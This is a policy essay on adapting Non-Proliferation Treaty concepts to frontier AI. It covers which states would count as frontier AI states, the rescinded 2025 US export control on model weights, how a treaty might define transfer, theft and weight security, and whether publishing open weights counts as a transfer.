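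Taiwan would qualify under a test based on chip production, though it fails every other test. Its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But "production" could also cover stages that happen in other countries. American companies design most of the chips, ASML builds the lithography machines in the Netherlands, and South Korean and American companies supply most of the high-speed memory. Taiwan has no leading model developer, but it could delay almost everyone else's training. This is a strong reason to bind it to rules on supply, but only a weak reason to let it keep systems that others must give up.

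### How fast the answers change

The set of countries that count as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT has stayed the same for more than half a century. Most of the AI tests would give different results within a few years, because the quantities they measure grow quickly. Emberson calculates, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that world AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 1% is 171,000. If growth continued at that pace for two years, 171,000 would be less than 0.1% of the total. A treaty that set its threshold at a fixed number of chips would soon count countries with a small share of world capacity as frontier AI states.

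A fixed capability threshold has the same defect. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, in two years a country could reach today's frontier with roughly a ninth of the computation needed now. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only months, so a country could host a very capable system without training one.

Drafters could instead define the class relative to the leader, for example as countries with at least a tenth of world capacity. That would keep the class small, but countries would move in and out of it. The American share of newly acquired capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and if that continued, China's share of world capacity, measured by performance, could fall below a tenth. China would be very unlikely to agree to surrender its models because American companies had bought more chips.

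The United Arab Emirates could come to count as a frontier AI state. It has announced data centres that would draw 5 gigawatts, about a quarter of what Europe 2031 projects for all of Europe by 2031. Brazil has announced two projects totalling 2.5 gigawatts. Many announced sites may never open, but if a treaty took three years to negotiate, the countries above its threshold when it entered into force could differ from those its drafters had in mind.

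Given these problems, a named list with a procedure for adding members looks more workable than any formula. The measurements would still be useful as evidence when a country asked to join. A fixed cutoff date would be just as stable, but any excluded country that later built a leading model would be in the same position as India under the NPT.

### What the existing proposals do

The main proposals avoid setting a test for which countries count as frontier AI states. The MIRI draft's bans apply to everyone, so no class of countries has special permission to build frontier AI. However, the draft gives decision-making power to the United States and China, whose Executive Council (Article III) sets policy, adopts the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the head of the technical body.

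The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the director-general urgently lowers a training limit, the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council could invite France or Britain to its discussions, but they would have no vote. The council must also agree unanimously before anyone transfers chip-making equipment, even between two parties, so China could block a Dutch sale to France.

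MIRI's commentary compares this council to the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA. None of its 35 members has a veto, so the permanent members of the UN Security Council are a closer parallel. The commentary leaves further seats to negotiation and predicts that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if the agreement serves their interests. Because the prohibitions apply equally, countries would argue over who gets a veto rather than who may keep frontier AI.

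MIRI's draft agreement could not track new chips without Taiwan, but China claims Taiwan and would object to its signing as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT either, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. MIRI suggests a similar declaration for AI, with routine and short-notice inspections. This would bring TSMC's factories under the rules without settling Taiwan's status. Taiwan would not gain a say in those rules, although the system would depend on its cooperation.

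Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, openly accept two classes of state. Their "NPT+" would confine the technology to a club of major powers. Members would agree on norms for using it, and other countries would get economic compensation and perhaps access to hosted models. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think this would be easier to negotiate than equal limits, because it protects the position of the countries whose consent matters most. It would also need less intrusive monitoring, since tracking goods that cross borders is easier than watching what each great power does at home.

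They argue against equal limits on historical grounds, finding no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, for instance, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look practical. This is a strong objection to the MIRI draft if governments see advanced AI as a weapon they could control, but a weaker one if they accept MIRI's premise that a superintelligence would destroy its makers too, because they would then have no reason to want one.

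NPT+ has no membership rule. The article refers to "a few great powers" and mentions China and the United States, so it is unclear whether France, Britain and the United Arab Emirates would count. It also makes the plan depend on whether outsiders can enjoy the technology's benefits without having the technology or its riskiest inputs. If an ordinary modern economy needs the same chips as a frontier laboratory, restricting those chips will be difficult or impossible.

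In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw the line between the major powers and "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the major powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Non-proliferation has the narrower aim of keeping chips, weights and dangerous capabilities from rogue actors. Governments would track chips, protect weights from theft and press companies to block malicious use.

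This avoids having to rank Britain against the Emirates, but someone must still decide which states are pariahs. Even China's place is unclear. It is one of the powers in the standoff, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* gives as its example of smuggling a facility in Singapore that illegally sends licensed chips to China. The paper also credits the NPT with uniting powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but the treaty's text never mentions terrorists. It mainly divides states that had tested a bomb from all the others, friendly or not. A non-transfer clause based on the paper would look more like a sanctions list than like Article I of the NPT.

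### Whether two classes can last

Critics usually object that a club of this kind is unjust and that the excluded states will eventually undermine it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues develop this point from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that AI will allow a similar bargain until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

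That argument concerns fairness between the leaders. It rules out a class consisting of the United States alone, whatever its share of the chips, but not one that includes China. Countries outside the class would have a different complaint, about the division itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that NPT+ would probably make a divided international order unavoidable. The NPT's own division was still causing resentment when the treaty came up for renewal in 1995. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls on a Nuclear Museum page that the nuclear "have-nots" were still criticizing American officials then and asking when they would stop testing.

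Yet those countries agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Under Article X, a majority could have chosen a further fixed period instead, which could have kept pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states. With 191 parties, the NPT is good evidence that countries will join an unequal treaty and stay in it for decades. MIRI's Technical Governance Team takes that level of membership as the minimum to aim for. In a LessWrong post, MIRI proposes attracting members by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, and penalising outsiders by banning imports of their AI services.

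The nuclear record gives less reason to expect that such a treaty would contain AI. Most members of the NPT had no weapons programme to abandon, and they gained a recognised right to civil nuclear energy. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the superpowers protected countries that complied and threatened those that did not. Limits on frontier AI would require many more countries to give up something they want for ordinary commercial reasons. Membership figures also don't show that four countries have nuclear weapons despite the treaty, and MIRI argues for an AI agreement on the assumption that even one such failure would be too many.

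Physical scarcity also helped the NPT, because a country without plutonium or enriched uranium could not build a bomb however much it resented the treaty. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold so completely, and that computing power is the nearest equivalent. If so, resentment would matter more, because excluded countries would be more able to catch up.

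The NPT has been stable, but *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024) warns that it risks becoming irrelevant through political stagnation and a failure to adapt to new technology. An AI treaty with fixed classes would face that danger much sooner. The NPT's original Article X offers a partial remedy, because it limited the unequal bargain to a first term of 25 years, followed by a vote. An AI treaty could set a much shorter term, so that excluded countries would know when they could next contest the list.

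### When companies hold the technology

Each of these schemes gives a status to countries, but companies hold most of the technology. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

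A test based on the chips a country hosts is harder to apply when a foreign company owns them. If an American company fills a data centre in Abu Dhabi with its own chips, either country could count them as its own or attribute them to the other. Training compute has the same ambiguity. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on rented capacity in Amazon's cloud, so that compute would count as Emirati under a test based on the developer's nationality, but as American under one based on who owns the chips.

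A company could also change a country's class by relocating. If a leading laboratory moved its headquarters and staff to the Emirates, that country would gain a frontier developer almost immediately. A nuclear arsenal could not move between countries in this way. If the treaty listed the frontier states by name, the move would at least not give the Emirates the right to keep frontier AI, though the laboratory would still have taken its know-how there.

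Copying Article I word for word would leave another gap, because a government could comply while a private company sold its model weights abroad. Miotti's draft avoids this by requiring each party to prohibit transfers. The MIRI draft's training rules require each party to refrain from large training runs and to forbid them to anyone in its jurisdiction. MIRI's commentary cites the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. A non-transfer clause for AI would need each party to make no transfers itself and to forbid them to anyone in its jurisdiction, and it should also cover companies' foreign subsidiaries.

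Emery-Xu and colleagues see an advantage in private ownership of frontier AI, because courts and regulators can punish a company more easily than anyone can punish a state. Even a country with no AI industry can fine a multinational that wants to do business there. But they warn that the advantage may not last, because once a treaty makes frontier AI a mark of national status, governments have a reason to take control of the companies that provide it.

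## The 2025 US export control on model weights and the meaning of transfer

Any ban on transferring model weights has to define a transfer. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, added model weights to its control list as entry 4E091. The entry was part of the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports. The department dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The text is still useful to a treaty drafter because the bureau had to decide who has received a file when the sender still has it.

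### Which models the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a hundred times the training cap in the MIRI draft. "Parameters" meant every value a model learns in training. The count of operations included fine-tuning and other later training, but not data collection and preparation. The bureau set the threshold this high because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

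The bureau chose to control weights rather than other parts of a model because rivals can often find the architecture and code in public or reconstruct them, whereas producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. It also thought a single leak could do lasting harm, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

Published weights were exempt, since US export controls do not apply to published information. Developers could also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a higher limit tied to the best published model. A third exemption covered closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one, because the bureau reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker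 than one available free.

That last exemption would have raised the threshold whenever someone published a better model. A Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing strong weights. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, the entry would probably now cover little beyond the newest closed models. A treaty with the same exemption would avoid pointless restrictions, but the developer most willing to publish would decide how much the treaty controlled.

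### Export, re-export and release

The entry relied on definitions in the general US export regulations. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a re-export is one from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. A release occurs when a foreign person learns controlled technology through inspection or a spoken or written exchange. If this happens inside the United States, it counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

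The entry classed weights as technology, so all these terms applied to them. A developer that uploaded a model from California to a server in Sweden would have exported it, even if the developer owned the server. The general regulations make an exception for end-to-end encrypted files, as long as nobody deliberately stores them in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But a server has to decrypt weights to run them, so the exception is more useful for backing up or moving weights than for running a model.

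According to National Law Review, the rule required no licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or listed allied countries. An American laboratory could therefore have let a Brazilian engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a licence, but it would have needed one to send them to a company in Brazil.

The rule required a licence for every destination but waived it for most dealings among allies. The allied group was the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve western European countries. Companies ultimately headquartered there could receive weights almost anywhere if the storage site met certain security requirements. The waiver did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau would by default refuse licences for companies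 based outside the group, such as Polish, Indian or Brazilian ones.

The need for a licence thus depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where its servers were. An American company could have kept a controlled model in its own secure data centre in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian company would have needed one to receive the same model in France.

The rule also applied to models that no American had trained. It treated a data centre abroad as a plant and the chips inside as major components of that plant. If US export law covered the chips, it also covered the weights produced with them, wherever those weights were sent. A French developer using Nvidia chips in Lyon would have needed American permission to send a model above the threshold to a Brazilian company, even after training the model further on uncontrolled chips.

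Many American nuclear agreements contain a similar claim, giving the United States a say over plutonium produced in reactors it has supplied. The parties to an AI treaty would not need such a rule for one another, because each could regulate the developers on its own territory. It could be useful against states outside the treaty that depend on the parties' chips, though those states never agreed to the rule.

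A handover inside the United States was harder to deal with. Suppose an American cloud company trained a model for the local subsidiary of a Brazilian group and gave it the finished weights. This would not be an export, because the weights would still be in the country, but the subsidiary could then send them to its Brazilian parent. The bureau warned cloud companies that they might have aided a violation if that happened, and told them to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model. A treaty that defined transfer only as movement across a border would have the same weakness.

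### The withdrawal and the law at the end of 2026

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge told enforcement staff not to apply it. The department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies, and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Chip companies such as Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

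These reasons concern the burden of the whole system and the way it ranked countries, not whether frontier weights are safe to export. A government could accept all of them and still support a narrower control on weights, but the guidance issued with the announcement dealt with chips.

The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 was also removed, and lists no new control on weights among the changes.

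Unpublished weights are still subject to the general export regulations, which can require a licence for heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran, for blacklisted organisations, and for some military and weapons uses. But the control list has no entry specific to weights, so an ordinary commercial sale may not need a licence, even if the buyer is Chinese. The November rule instead restricts Chinese companies' remote use of large numbers of advanced chips in other countries. In January 2025 the government had proposed controlling copies of frontier models, without adding restrictions on using them over a network.

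### What arms treaties mean by transfer

In US export law, "transfer (in-country)" is the narrowest of the three terms for moving an item. In the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates the trade in conventional weapons, "transfer" is the broadest term, covering export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The treaty leaves states to define those activities in national law. It does not cover arms that a state moves abroad for its own use and still owns, such as tanks that its army ships to a foreign base.

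The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the transfer of chemical weapons without defining "transfer". Its verification annex sets more specific rules for the most dangerous chemicals, which states may keep in small amounts for purposes such as medical research. A party may send these chemicals only to another party, the recipient may not pass them to a third state, and both governments must notify the inspectorate at least thirty days before the transfer.

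The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines comes closer to defining transfer. Under the convention, transfer involves moving mines into or out of national territory and also passing on title to and control over them. Governments have disagreed about whether movement alone counts as transfer, which matters when American forces carry their own mines across an ally's territory.

These treaties suggest that a transfer could be defined as a change of possession, of title or of control. Possession is an awkward test for model weights because they can be copied. If a treaty defined transfer as passing possession from one party to another, a developer that sent a copy of its weights could argue that no transfer had taken place because it still had the original.

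Title is a worse test of transfer. A developer can license a copy of a model and keep legal ownership, and the recipient can run it just as well. Title can also change without any file moving, as when a foreign company buys the developer.

The term "control" fits model weights better if it means practical power rather than legal authority. Anyone with a copy has that power regardless of what a contract allows, and several people can have it at once without needing each other's permission.

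A workable definition would therefore depend only on what the recipient gains. A transfer would occur when a holder gives someone outside its own organisation the practical ability to copy the weights, or to run them without the holder's continuing consent. Giving customers access to a hosted model would not be a transfer, because the provider can cut them off. The definition would cover a foreign takeover of the developer, even if the servers did not move.

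### Four ways a copy can reach another country

The table applies this definition, the January 2025 rule and the three tests to four events. It assumes an American developer and a model above the threshold.

| Event | Under the January 2025 rule | What changes | Is it a transfer, and by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy sent to a foreign government | Export; treatment depends on the country | Possession and practical control; title may not | Yes, by the sender |
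| A copy placed in the developer's own data centre abroad | Export, usually without a licence if the site is secure | Location only | No |
| A copy given to an ally's company under contract | Export, without a licence if the site is secure | Possession and practical control; title usually does not | Yes, by the developer |
| Theft by a foreign intelligence service | Unlicensed export or release by the thief | Possession and practical control; title does not | No; the thief acquires the weights unlawfully |

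The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the January 2025 US rule differ most clearly on sending a copy of a model to a foreign government. Applied to model weights, Article I of the treaty would forbid this even if the recipient were a close ally, while the US rule was designed to let allies receive models. A drafter who wants to permit sharing within an alliance therefore cannot keep the wording of Article I.

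Export officials care whether a developer stores a model in a data centre abroad, because another government may be able to reach the file there. A non-transfer clause is about who has the file, so this storage would not count as a transfer while the developer remains the only holder. The exclusion in the Arms Trade Treaty supports this reading, although it covers only states. Banning the practice could also cause practical problems, since the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

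Still, the host government could enter the building, and local staff or a landlord might have physical access to the machines. The bureau judged that sending weights abroad adds some risk of theft even when the destination is an ally with strong export controls. A treaty could address this by requiring the developer to report and protect the site. The developer would be responsible for a transfer if it handed over the keys, but a seizure of the servers by the host government would count as theft.

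Sending model weights to an ally's company under contract is still a transfer. The contract can limit how the company uses the model, forbid it to pass the weights on and require it to delete them at the end, but nobody can prove afterwards that it deleted every copy. The January rule relied on its re-export provisions, which would have required the company to have American permission, or a valid exception, to send the weights to another country.

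A treaty that allowed such sharing could borrow the chemical weapons annex's requirement of advance notice from both governments and its ban on onward transfer. The ban would also have to bind the recipient's state, but a literal copy of Article I would not bind an ally outside the top class. The notices would record only the first copy, so the two governments' records would still agree if the company made ten more.

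### Thirteen minutes

The bureau warned that stolen weights could go anywhere in the world "instantaneously", which is only a slight exaggeration. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transmit it in 800 seconds, or about thirteen minutes. At two bytes per parameter, transmission takes about twenty-seven minutes.

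The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. In thirty days, the same link could carry 3,240 copies of the model, and an inspector would find nothing missing because copying leaves the original in place.

The developer has a better chance of noticing the theft. Ansari observes that cloud companies already record network traffic for billing and other commercial purposes. At roughly four bytes per token, a terabyte is about 250 billion tokens, far more than a server that only answers users' questions should send to a single address. A thief could attract less attention by using 1% of the link, but the theft would then take twenty-two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months.

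These measures work only for someone with access to the developer's network, and few governments would give a rival's inspectors that access. They also don't detect someone carrying the file out on a memory card, and a card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. A treaty body would be more likely to learn of a transfer at the receiving end, from an informant or from a powerful model running in a country where nobody had trained one. The developer might recognise its own model from its answers, but that would not show whether someone had given the model away or stolen it.

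### Theft and the duty to secure weights

Calling theft a transfer would stretch the word too far, because the victim has not agreed to anything. If a treaty put the victim in breach, an intelligence service could make its rival a violator by stealing from it. US export law holds the thief responsible, since a person who causes the release of controlled technology to himself needs the same licence as an exporter. That principle is sound, even though a foreign spy agency will not comply with it.

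The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers theft only in part. A non-nuclear-weapon state that stole a warhead would breach Article II, but if one nuclear-weapon state stole a warhead from another, neither would breach Articles I to III. This gap matters little because nuclear-weapon states can build their own warheads. In AI, the leading countries have the strongest reasons to steal from each other, and a treaty that copied these articles would let China and the United States take each other's model weights. An AI treaty should forbid every party from acquiring controlled weights without the holder's consent.

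Holding only the thief responsible would leave a loophole, because a government could disguise a deliberate transfer as theft. It could tell a laboratory to leave a server unprotected, let a friendly foreign intelligence service copy the weights and then complain about espionage. Investigators of a warhead theft could at least look for a missing weapon and a damaged vault, but a staged theft of weights might leave the same network records as a real one.

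Theft has also spread technology without a transfer. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan returned to Pakistan from the Netherlands with centrifuge designs belonging to the European enrichment company Urenco, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. The Dutch still had the designs and had not agreed to share them. Articles I to III of the NPT did not oblige the Netherlands to protect them.

A treaty therefore needs a separate duty to secure weights. Governments have accepted similar duties for nuclear material, though outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1980 convention on physical protection, which a 2005 amendment extended, requires its parties to guard civilian nuclear material against theft. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty also requires parties involved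 in a transfer to take measures against diversion.

The January rule offers a starting point for the technical requirements, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in plain text. Data centres holding controlled weights had to meet the strictest standard the US government sets for cloud services handling unclassified information, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Operators also needed ways to detect tampering, plans to prevent the seizure of chips, and either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response time.

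Because the rule was an export control, it applied these requirements to storage and data centres abroad. Under the rule, a company that kept its only copy of the weights in California would have had no comparable duty. A treaty would have to protect the original as well, because stealing one copy is enough. It would also need a standard that did not depend on American accreditation, which China would be unlikely to accept.

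The state should be in breach if it fails to require and enforce the agreed measures, even if nothing is stolen. A theft despite those measures should not count as a breach, because no laboratory can promise to stop a major intelligence service every time. Treating every theft as a breach would also give governments a reason to hide thefts when the other parties most need to know about them. The treaty could instead require prompt reporting and treat concealment as a violation.

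Inspection is the hardest part of this duty to arrange, since a detailed account of a laboratory's defences would help a thief. Annual certificates from assessors whom both sides trust would reveal less than visits by a rival's officials, but would give the rival less assurance. Ansari suggests that hardware for monitoring AI computing should show when someone has tampered with it, rather than be impossible to break into. The same standard would suit the storage of weights, because reliable evidence of a break-in would help to distinguish theft from deliberate transfer.

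The technology for securing model weights is only partly ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates weight security "medium", meaning that it needs significant effort before anyone can use it in practice. One possible safeguard is a model that runs only on particular hardware, so that a thief would have to take the machines as well as the file. The paper rates that idea "low", its category for technologies without a working prototype or a full definition.

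## Publishing model weights as transfer to any recipient whatsoever

A developer can also give its weights to everybody at once by publishing them. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which immediately became the strongest open-weight model. A clause worded like Article I of the NPT would forbid a frontier AI state from transferring such a model "to any recipient whatsoever". Lawyers could disagree about whether publication breaks that clause, and the clause is of little use if publication is allowed.

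Moonshot first offered the model on 23 October through its own apps and API. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they had appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Moonshot could have switched the model off during the twelve days before the weights were released, but nobody has been able to since.

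Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, more than twice the memory of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Few individuals can run the full model, but many companies, universities and governments can.

Article I binds states, and Moonshot is a private company. Under the general law of state responsibility, a company's act counts as the state's own only in special cases, such as when the state directs it, and official praise is not enough. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* advertised the upcoming release of the earlier Kimi K3's weights, but it does not show that any government ordered the release. A clause would therefore reach Moonshot only if, as in Miotti's draft, it also required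 each state to stop its companies from making transfers.

### Whether a publication has a recipient

The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" covers everyone. Anyone who downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can copy and run it without the company's consent, and a transfer clause for weights should be about this practical control. It would also be strange to forbid Moonshot to send the file to one laboratory in Brazil but let it send the file to all of them. On this reading, publication is the clearest possible breach, and it happens at the upload, because Moonshot can no longer choose who gets the model after that.

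A government that wanted to protect its open-weight developers could reply that a transfer needs an identified recipient. Article II of the NPT covers receiving a weapon from a transferor, and the supply rules that grew out of the treaty assume a known buyer. Under *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), which the IAEA circulated, the 48 governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should authorise a transfer of listed items only after the recipient's government formally promises not to use them in a nuclear explosive. If the recipient passes the items on, the next recipient has to give the same assurances. Nobody can make such promises for the unknown people who will download a file. On this reading, publication is a separate act from transfer, and drafters who wanted to forbid it would have named it.

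The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The purpose of a non-proliferation clause strongly supports treating publication as a breach. The ordinary meaning of "transfer" gives less support, because people say that a newspaper publishes a story, not that it transfers the story to its readers.

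The way Moonshot published its weights makes the narrower reading harder to defend. It uploaded them to Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face is an identifiable recipient, and it now distributes the model to everyone else. If a treaty bound both countries, China might have to answer for the upload and the United States for the downloads. But a developer could avoid the problem with the upload by offering the file from its own servers.

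Copyright lawyers faced a similar question in the 1990s, when it was unclear whether distribution rules developed for physical copies covered posting a song online. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 gave authors a separate right over the "making available to the public" of their works. An AI treaty could likewise forbid parties to transfer covered weights or make them available to the public. Inspectors would not need to prove that anyone had downloaded the file. Publication would also be much easier to detect than a private transfer, since strangers have to be able to find a published model. Inspectors could detect even an anonymous leak, though they would not know who was responsible.

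### The published exclusion

Export-control systems usually do the opposite and exempt information that is already public. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's annex controls technology for the items it lists, but its technology note exempts information "in the public domain" and basic scientific research (as reproduced in a South African government gazette). The EU (2025) has the same exemption for nuclear technology in its list of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses.

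The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, follows the same rule. Global Affairs Canada's version also exempts the minimum information needed for a patent application. A companion note covers software, and the EU text on EU Monitor exempts most software that is generally available to the public or in the public domain. The exclusion could therefore apply whether a government classed model weights as technology or as software. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to Wassenaar.

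US export rules class information made available to the public as "published" and do not control it. The January 2025 rule kept this exemption for model weights. With a few exceptions, an American company can post unclassified technology on a public website without a licence, even if it would need one to send the same technology to a single customer in Shanghai.

Export controls exclude public information partly because controlling it would be futile. An export official cannot keep Iran from reading a manual that is available in technical libraries. The exclusion also lets scientists publish their work, and in the United States it avoids conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that this protection extends to software source code. It is harder to say whether it extends to model weights, which are trillions of numbers that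 no person can read.

Information that is already public can reasonably be excluded from control because controlling it would be futile. This does not justify letting someone publish it in the first place, but the exclusion often permits that, because publishing the information removes it from control.

This does less harm in the nuclear field, where secrecy laws apply before export rules do. American law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government used that law to obtain a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Readers of the article would still have needed plutonium to build a bomb. No such secrecy law covers an ordinary commercial AI model, and its published weights are a finished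 product.

An AI treaty that copied the exclusion would penalise a developer for sending its weights to one foreign partner but not for publishing them. A company that wanted to supply a forbidden customer could avoid the penalty by publishing the weights first.

The exclusion is also odd because it depends on licence terms, which would make no difference to a criminal who had downloaded the weights. Wassenaar's definition of the public domain requires that information be available without restrictions on its further dissemination, although ordinary copyright does not count as a restriction. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, in *Data Points*, describes Kimi K3's licence as restrictive, and K3.1 Pro also has its own licence. If a licence limited redistribution, the weights could remain controlled, while weights released without any restrictions would be exempt.

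Governments can narrow the exclusion when a file is close to being a finished weapon. A 2020 US rule keeps certain files for making firearms under export control even when someone posts them online, if they are ready for use in a 3D printer or similar machine. The rule does not cover books about how guns work. A treaty could similarly control working weights but not research papers about how to train them.

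### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Publication matters less if open-weight models are far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because a given model's lag grows by a day every day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

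The average lag over a longer period is somewhat longer than Kimi's at release. Epoch AI puts the mean since January 2026 at four months on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. All these figures count from the public release of a closed model, so the lag behind the laboratories' private models may be longer.

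Open-weight models have been further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer lag comes from the simulated attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

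Moonshot also tried to make its release less useful to hackers. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Its hacking ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

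It then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained without the cuts exploited 90.5% of the flaws within three attempts, and the published version exploited 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 exploited 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash exploited 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. A developer can reduce a dangerous skill before release without ruining the model, but this kind of filtering could not replace a treaty's restrictions on publication.

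### What a clause buys if one developer stays outside

If a treaty forbids publication and every open-weight developer but one obeys it, the delay it achieves is the non-complying developer's lag behind the closed frontier minus the lag of the developer that would otherwise have published first. Raschka's figures allow a rough calculation for Claude Fable 5.1, which reached its score on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published a model of that level 64 days later.

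| Developer outside the treaty | Lag at release | When weights of this level become public | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 64 days | 4 November 2026 | None |
| One as far behind as Amazon | 175 days | 23 February 2027 | 111 days |
| One a year behind | 365 days | 1 September 2027 | 301 days |

The clause would delay open-weight models by about three and a half months if the developer outside the treaty is as slow as Amazon, and not at all if it is Moonshot. The result depends almost entirely on who stays out of the treaty, so one that included the United States but not China would have little effect on open-weight models.

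These lags would change under a real treaty. An outsider would slow down because it could no longer build on new weights published by its competitors. But the last outsider would have a strong commercial reason to stay outside, because it would have the market for downloadable frontier models to itself, which could attract money and staff. Publishing weights need not ruin a developer's business, since Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access after releasing its weights.

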